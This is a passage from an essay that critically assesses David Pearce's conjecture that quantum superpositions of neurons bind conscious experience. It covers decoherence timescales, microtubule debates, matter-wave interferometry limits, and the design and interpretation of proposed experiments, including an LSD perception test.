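Decoherence also has no equivalent of the shutter that separates one picture in a film from the next. Interference fades gradually, and Tegmark's time marks the point at which it has fallen to 37 per cent. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) raises a similar objection to the whole debate. For a standard kind of noise, some quantum correlation survives at any finite strength, so a cut-off reflects only a chosen tolerance. The paper adds that a decoherence time describes a superposition left to itself, whereas everything in the brain interacts repeatedly with its surroundings. The figure of 10¹⁷ frames is therefore a count of decay times and does not show that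 10¹⁷ separate states occurred.

A succession of frames would require something to create a new superposition each time the last one faded. The lost phases do not return from the surroundings, and Pearce lists the molecular mechanism among the problems still to solve. He could instead say that experience is a continuous flow of partly coherent states rather than a series of discrete frames. Some coherence always survives over distances shorter than the wavelength of the colliding particles, about 0.03 nanometres. But that is true of the ions in any warm salty liquid, and it doesn't link one neuron to another.

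The timescales also raise a problem of distance, which neither Tegmark nor Pearce works out. Light travels at 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, so in 10⁻²⁰ seconds it covers 3 picometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom. Even in the 10⁻¹⁷ seconds that Dewan's formula allows, light covers only 3 nanometres, which is less than the gap between two neurons at a synapse. No signal could therefore coordinate a colour neuron with a motion neuron several centimetres away within a single frame.

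This does not rule out a shared quantum state, because entangled particles can show correlations at any distance without exchanging a signal at the time. But something must have set up the entanglement earlier, and it must have survived since then. Light takes about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to travel five centimetres, so even an influence moving at that speed would have to preserve coherence for more than ten billion times the lifetime of a frame, and nerve signals are far slower. An ordinary correlation can survive the journey, with both neurons firing because the same red ball is in view, but Pearce says this kind of synchrony cannot bind them.

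Relativity makes matters worse, because two observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The discrepancy is vx/c², where v is their relative speed, x is the distance between the events and c is the speed of light. For someone walking past at one metre per second, the discrepancy across a ten-centimetre brain is about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, or a hundred frames. Which states of a colour neuron and a motion neuron share a frame would therefore depend on the observer's motion. A physicist can write down a quantum state from either point of view, but Pearce would have to say which description, if either, corresponds to the moments of a person's experience.

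### Selection, memory and report

Even if the frames exist, Pearce has to explain why people normally experience an orderly world, since most ways of combining neurons' activity would be nonsense. He appeals to "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of how the familiar classical world emerges from quantum mechanics. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* (Schlosshauer, 2005) explains that people usually learn about an object indirectly, for instance from light that has bounced off it. Only the states that are least disturbed by interactions with their surroundings leave many copies of the same information there. These states seem objective because many observers can read different copies and agree.

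Pearce thinks something similar happens inside the brain. States that represent the world usefully, such as the sight of an approaching lion, would resist decoherence slightly better than "psychotic" ones, such as the sight of a flying purple dragon. He says evolution needs only the slightest inherited tendency of this kind. Animals with it would have more orderly experiences and leave more offspring, while the rapidly multiplying states within each brain competed in a similar way.

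But Zurek's theory seems to select the wrong states. Schlosshauer applies decoherence to neurons, using Tegmark's estimate, and finds that the firing and resting states are robust, while the surroundings destroy superpositions of the two. If quantum Darwinism selects states in the brain, it selects the classical patterns of firing that Pearce regards as unbound. There is also no reason it would select the percept of a lion over that of a dragon, since both consist of some neurons firing and others resting, and a water molecule collides with an ion in the same way whatever the neuron represents. The connections between neurons, shaped by evolution and learning, already explain why the lion pattern tends to occur when a lion is there.

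Ordinary natural selection can favour longer-lasting superpositions only if they change what an animal does. A mutation that doubled the life of a frame from 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds would help the animal only if it altered whether or when some neuron fired. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, cite evidence that recording firing times to within about a millisecond captures nearly all their information. The finest timing they mention is about a microsecond, in the hearing of barn owls. Even a microsecond would contain 10¹⁴ frames of 10⁻²⁰ seconds each. Litt and colleagues conclude that the brain can treat effects this brief as noise.

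Memory and speech raise the same question. Someone can remember or report seeing a red ball only if the experience leaves a trace in the connections between neurons or in the movements of the mouth. Pearce accepts that memories form over hundreds of milliseconds or longer, and describes quantum binding as the "bedrock" beneath the usual account of learning. A memory could then depend only on what a vast number of frames had in common. The obvious common feature is the pattern of neurons that were firing throughout, but that pattern would leave the same trace whether or not the neurons were ever in superposition.

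Pearce can answer that, on his view, no brain could have the same physics without the same experience. But that doesn't explain why binding evolved. Natural selection can only act on physical differences between brains if they affect behavior, and Pearce has yet to identify a difference in coherence, at these timescales, that would make one animal behave differently from another. Until he does, people's reports of a unified experience are not evidence for the frames either, since neurons firing in the ordinary way would produce the same words.

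### The dispute over microtubules

Much of the published argument with Tegmark concerns microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance moving along a tube, carrying a charge about a thousand times that of one ion, and calculated that it could be in two places at once for 10⁻¹³ seconds. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2000), Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski defended the Penrose–Hameroff theory, objecting that it concerns proteins in a superposition of two shapes, not a moving disturbance. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) lists their changes to Tegmark's calculation, including changes to the electrical properties of the surrounding material and possible shielding.

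Rosa and Faber (2004), in *Quantum Models of Mind*, report that a revision of Tegmark's calculation gave a decoherence time of between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. When they put distances like Tegmark's into the revised formula, they got only 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Their own estimates ranged from 10⁻⁹ down to 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on the kind of electrical interaction. They still thought a quantum theory of mind could survive if decoherence replaced gravitational collapse, an idea closer to Pearce's than to Penrose's.

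Recent work has not settled how quickly decoherence happens. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025), Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos get about 10⁻⁶ seconds from a model in which ordered water inside the microtubule protects the quantum state, and they propose experiments to check it. Dewan argues that Tegmark's method cannot exclude longer times if a microtubule's surroundings have a long enough memory, but does not show that they do. The estimates differ mostly because they describe different states in different surroundings.

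Even the longest of these times would barely support the case for superpositions of whole neurons. Rosa and Faber report that Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski accepted Tegmark's result for neurons and disputed only the one for microtubules. A neuron that is both firing and resting still has a million sodium ions in two places, however well a microtubule protects its own quantum state. Tegmark adds that if a long-lived quantum process existed somewhere in the brain, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons to affect conscious experience. The same objection applies to the physicist Matthew Fisher's proposal that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms store quantum information in the brain. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* gives his estimates of the nuclei's coherence time as about a second in solution and about a day inside a protective cluster of molecules.

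Pearce could locate binding in microtubules instead of neuronal firing. Light travels 300 metres in 10⁻⁶ seconds, so the problem of distance would largely disappear. But he would need a way to link the microtubules of separate neurons without relying on their firing, and he would have to explain how a microtubule's state relates to colour or motion. Researchers identify colour and motion neurons by when they fire, and Pearce's prediction of a structural match relies on that identification. Microtubules also occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, as Litt and colleagues point out, so coherence inside them would not by itself distinguish a brain from a plant.

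## Carrying out the experiment and reading its results

Pearce thinks an experiment on neurons grown in a dish could show whether the frames exist. He rules out experiments on living people or cats for the foreseeable future.

### The protocol and its gaps

The experiment has four steps.

1. Grow a network of living neurons in several layers, connect it to a device that delivers inputs and reads outputs, and train it to recognise a variety of inputs.
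2. For each input, record which neurons fire together. On the textbook account, these neurons process the features of the object.
3. Probe the network on timescales below a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) for interference, which would reveal neurons in superposition.
4. Compare the neurons in superposition with the neurons that fired together. Pearce predicts that they are exactly the same ones.

Training the network and recording its firing are ordinary neuroscience. Pearce concedes that present techniques cannot perform the probe, but he calls the experiment clean and decisive, partly because the prediction does not depend on which molecules sustain the superpositions. This description is too generous, because he leaves out most of what an experimenter would need to know.

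Pearce gives no design for the apparatus. He names molecular matter-wave interferometry, in which experimenters send particles through gratings, but does not explain how to apply it to a dish of connected cells. Using a very short flash of light instead would destroy the molecules being examined. If the flash lasted 10⁻²⁰ seconds, Tegmark's estimate of how long a neuron stays in superposition, its photon energies would have to be spread over at least ħ/(2 × 10⁻²⁰ s), or about 33,000 electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes only a few electronvolts.

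Pearce also doesn't say what quantity to measure. Recording which neurons fire is not enough. Suppose three neurons are in a superposition of all firing and all resting, (1,1,1) + (0,0,0). Electrodes would record all three firing on half of the runs and all three resting on the other half. They would record the same results if the neurons had been in a definite but unknown state on each run. The two cases differ only in whether the patterns have a fixed phase relation. To detect that, an experimenter must bring the patterns back together, as the two routes of an electron come together at a screen. For neurons, this would mean steering both patterns to the same end state, with a million sodium ions per cell and every water molecule they had disturbed arranged identically.

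Pearce also leaves out the statistics. An interference pattern builds up over many repetitions, and the phase difference θ has to be the same each time. If θ varied at random from one frame to the next, the average of cos θ would be zero, and the interference would vanish from the data even if every frame were perfectly coherent. Pearce doesn't say how to keep θ steady or how many stray neurons would make a match a failure. He needs to allow for some, because he believes that nonsensical superpositions occur in brains, though very rarely.

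### How matter-wave interferometry works

Every moving object has a wavelength λ = h/(mv), where h is Planck's constant, m is the object's mass and v is its speed. Pearce's example is C60, a hollow ball of sixty carbon atoms, which physicists sent through a grating in 1999. Its mass is 720 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), or 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms. At 160 metres per second its wavelength is

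λ = 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ / (1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ × 160) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

The heaviest particles to have shown this kind of interference are sodium clusters about 8 nanometres wide. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) reports interference of clusters that each contain more than 7,000 atoms and weigh more than 170,000 daltons. Gerlich's 2026 conference abstract, *Probing quantum mechanics with nanoparticle matter-wave interferometry*, still gives that figure as the team's result.

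The clusters fly through three gratings made of ultraviolet laser light, with bright and dark bands that repeat every 133 nanometres. The first grating ionises any cluster that passes through a bright band, removing it from the beam. The rest pass through narrow gaps, about 10 nanometres wide according to the University of Vienna's *Metal clumps in quantum state*. Confining a cluster so tightly makes its sideways momentum uncertain, so its wave spreads across several bands by the time it reaches the second grating, 0.983 metres further on. There the light shifts the wave's phase by different amounts in different places. The parts of the wave then interfere and form stripes at the third grating. The experimenters slide that grating sideways and count the clusters that get through at each position.

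The contrast of the stripes is V = (Smax − Smin)/(Smax + Smin), where Smax and Smin are the highest and lowest cluster counts. The best value at this mass was 0.10, or 110 clusters at a peak for every 90 at a trough.

Particles on ordinary paths would also cast a striped shadow through three gratings, so stripes alone do not prove interference. Pedalino and colleagues therefore varied the laser power in the second grating, and the contrast changed as quantum theory predicts, not as classical physics predicts. Clusters of 400,000 to 1,000,000 daltons produced much stronger stripes (V = 0.66), but these were not evidence of a quantum state, because the two theories predict the same stripes in this apparatus at such short wavelengths. An experiment on neurons would also need a classical prediction for comparison, which Pearce does not provide.

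### The gap between a cluster and a cell

A cell 12 micrometres across weighs about a nanogram, or 6 × 10¹⁴ daltons, which is 3.5 billion times the mass of the record clusters. At the clusters' speed, its wavelength would be 4 × 10⁻²⁴ metres, hundreds of millions of times smaller than a proton.

Short wavelengths require long instruments. The gratings must stand roughly d²/λ apart, where d is the spacing of the bands. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the flight time between gratings, md²/h. The speed cancels out, so sending the cell through more slowly would shorten the instrument but not the wait. With the Vienna team's gratings, the figures are:

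| Object | Mass (daltons) | Wavelength at 160 m/s (metres) | Flight time between gratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C60 | 720 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Sodium cluster | 170,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.5 milliseconds |
| Cell of one nanogram | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10 months |

The cell would also be about ninety bands wide, so these gratings could not sort cells by position at all.

Pedalino and colleagues think a vertical instrument could conceivably interfere particles one hundred times heavier, but a cell would still be about 35 million times too heavy. Other groups want to interfere microparticles. *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026) describes one such experiment, which nobody has yet carried out. Light would push the particle along two paths separated by Δx = ħkT/m, where ħk is the momentum the light transfers, T is the time allowed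 and m is the particle's mass. For a nanogram cell pushed by one photon of visible light, the paths would be about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart after one second, less than the width of a proton.

Physicists can measure how far an experiment pushes quantum mechanics by the distance between superposed positions as well as by mass. Pedalino and colleagues cite an experiment in which other physicists put a vibrating crystal into a superposition. The crystal's effective mass was 16 micrograms, far heavier than a cell, but its two positions were only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres apart. A sodium cluster spreads over more than ten times its own width. In *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems*, Yadin and Fadel (2026) argue that physicists need a precise definition of a macroscopic quantum state before they can judge how well such experiments probe large scales. For Pearce's purpose, the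 size of the gap matters less than what these instruments measure.

### Why heavier particles would not be enough

A matter-wave interferometer detects the motion of a particle as a whole. *Colloquium* (2011), a review of interference with clusters and molecules, states that the compound "interferes as a single entity". The wave describes where the particle's centre of mass might be, not what its parts are doing. The parts matter only if they end up in different states on the two paths, because the difference then records which path the particle took, as an air molecule bouncing off it would. If their internal state is the same on both paths, the interference keeps its full strength, whatever that state is. *On the Classical Limit of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) similarly notes that the particle can be in any mixed state, meaning a statistical mixture of quantum states, and still interfere.

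So even if physicists one day sent a whole neuron through such an instrument and saw perfect stripes, they would learn only that the cell had taken two paths at once. They would not learn whether it was in a superposition of firing and resting, let alone whether it shared a state with another neuron. Pearce's conjecture is about those internal, shared states. Showing interference with a heavier object than before would be further evidence that quantum mechanics holds for large objects, which he already assumes.

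The conditions are also incompatible with life. The Vienna team forms its clusters in gas at 77 kelvin and flies them, one by one, through an ultra-high vacuum, so that almost nothing can record their paths. Each cluster stays in superposition for about a hundredth of a second. A working neuron has to be warm, wet and connected to its neighbours, and in a vacuum its water would boil or freeze. Pearce acknowledges that experimenters cannot cool a functioning network as they can a molecule. He treats testing a network as a harder version of the same task, but it requires a different kind of measurement, which nobody has designed.

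### Reading the results

Pearce accepts that his conjecture would be refuted if experimenters used a suitable probe and saw no interference. He describes this result as a breakdown of the superposition principle in neurons, as would happen if quantum states really collapse. But decoherence also hides interference, without any collapse. If a superposition has a coherence time of 10⁻²⁰ seconds and the probe acts 10⁻¹⁸ seconds after it forms, the interference has shrunk to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of its original strength. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the remaining interference would take some 10⁸⁷ runs. If the coherence time were 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, as Dewan's correction implies, the same probe would be fast enough. A null result would therefore be little evidence against the conjecture until experimenters had measured the decoherence rate and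 shown that their probe could detect a superposition that brief.

To establish collapse, researchers would have to find more loss of interference than the surroundings can explain. Pedalino and colleagues scaled their predicted contrast down to 78 per cent to allow for vibration, misalignment and decoherence, and did not treat the shortfall as a sign of collapse. With neurons, researchers could vary the temperature or ion concentration, which should change any loss caused by the surroundings but not loss caused by a fundamental breakdown of superposition.

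If the probe did find interference, it would support Pearce only if it involved the neurons that respond to what the subject is perceiving, because anyone who thinks quantum mechanics applies to the brain already expects brief superpositions there. Pearce gives the example of someone who sees a chair while the superpositions typically detected involve the neurons that fire together at the sight of a hippopotamus. In that case, he would accept that the interference was noise and the conjecture false. This commits him to a test the conjecture could fail, but the test remains vague until he says how much noise he would allow.

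The remaining possibility is that the neurons in superposition are exactly the ones that fired together. Pearce says that such a match would be impossible or vastly improbable on any classical account. But sodium ions pour through the membranes of firing neurons and not of resting ones, so a probe sensitive to moving ions would single out the active cells whether or not quantum states bind them. The match would be vastly improbable if the neurons showing interference were a random selection, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten neurons from a hundred.

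Comparing two lists of neurons also can't show that the neurons share a state. If each firing neuron were in its own separate superposition, the lists would still match perfectly, but the neurons would lack the kind of unity Pearce needs. Experimenters would have to measure several neurons jointly and find correlations that separate states cannot produce. A useful control would be to train two cultures in separate dishes and make them fire at the same moment. If the probe registered a match across both dishes, it would be detecting simultaneous activity, not binding.

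### What a match would support

A match that survived these checks would be very surprising, and strong evidence that neurons share quantum states when they process an object. It would not show that the physical world consists of experience. A materialist could hold that the shared state gives rise to a unified mind without accepting that electrons have even rudimentary experience. A match would also fit other quantum theories of consciousness. Neven and colleagues, for example, propose in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024) that an experience occurs whenever a superposition forms. Pearce needs his argument about binding to derive superposed neurons from idealism, so a match would support his idealism indirectly at best.

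A failure would not refute the idealism either, because someone could still claim that matter is experiential and conclude that tiny experiences combine without quantum coherence, as Coleman proposes. Pearce does say that a failure would defeat his attempt to save physicalism. In a blog comment, *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”*, he says dualism seems unavoidable if neither classical nor quantum physics can explain binding.

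Using a culture creates a further problem, because the experimenters would have no independent sign that the dish contained an experience. Pearce says the trained network "reports seeing" an object, but its output only distinguishes one input from another. Digital computers can do that too, and he denies that they have unified experience. A match would link superposition to firing, but the evidence linking firing to experience would still come from studies of people.

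The same uncertainty makes a failure harder to interpret. Pearce thinks neurons behave classically in dreamless sleep, so a defender of the conjecture could say that the culture had never been awake. Pearce has ruled out this defense by stating that a failure in a trained network would refute him. For direct evidence about experience, researchers would need a person who could say whether they saw the object, ideally one who saw the same picture on some trials but not on others.

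### The LSD experiment

Gómez Emilsson has carried out a far simpler experiment that is easy to mistake for a test of Pearce's conjecture. Some people on high doses of LSD report seeing several versions of events at once, such as a friend both standing up and staying on the couch. In Qualia Computing's *LSD and Quantum Measurements* (2016), he asked whether they might be perceiving several branches of Everett's multiverse, or whether their brains were merely failing to suppress predictions of what the friend might do.

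Participants watched three white squares move down a black screen. About every 16 milliseconds, each square dropped one pixel and jumped one or four pixels left or right. A quantum random number generator chose one square's jumps during the trial, while an ordinary random number generator had fixed the paths of the other two beforehand. If people on psychedelics could see several branches, the quantum square should have looked like a blur of many paths, and they could have picked it out. Anyone else would be right about a third of the time by guessing.

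Three people took part. Gómez Emilsson did the task sober and after two beers, and two anonymous volunteers did it sober and on drugs. The totals were 90 sober trials, 120 on LSD, 275 on the psychedelic 2C-B, 130 on LSD and 2C-B together, and 60 on DMT. No condition differed significantly from chance, and neither volunteer noticed one square behaving differently from the others. With 120 trials, someone guessing would get about 40 right, and conventional statistical significance would require about 50, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

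Gómez Emilsson concluded that unsuppressed predictions were the more likely explanation. He added that neither volunteer had entered the state in question, and that the random numbers took about 0.9 seconds to reach the screen. A faster connection would probably not have helped, because on Everett's account the viewer in each branch sees only one path, with or without LSD. Gómez Emilsson's hypothesis depended on drugs changing how the brain interacts with its quantum surroundings, an assumption he called extremely far-fetched.

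Pearce's conjecture is instead about superpositions inside the brain. He thinks everyone has them while awake or dreaming and experiences them as ordinary, definite objects. In his comment on the experiment, Pearce praised Gómez Emilsson for publishing a negative result and said that his own conjecture holds whether someone is sober or on LSD. Both he and his critics would have predicted chance performance, so the result doesn't count for or against his conjecture.

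### The state of the test in 2026

Pearce says in the same comment that he has not been able to think of a desktop experiment to test his conjecture. He calls the interferometry test simple in concept but horrendously difficult in practice, and sometimes doubts that anyone will ever do it. In a post collected on his website, HedWeb, he blames philosophy more than technology. He argues that scientists would surely find a cleaner way to refute him if they accepted that classical physics cannot explain binding, but that most find the idea too strange to spend time on. He may be right about their reluctance, but he has not specified what to measure, so a physicist who wanted to help would have to start by working that out. According to Gómez Emilsson, Pearce openly acknowledged at the session in Mexico in May 2026 that he had made no experimental progress.
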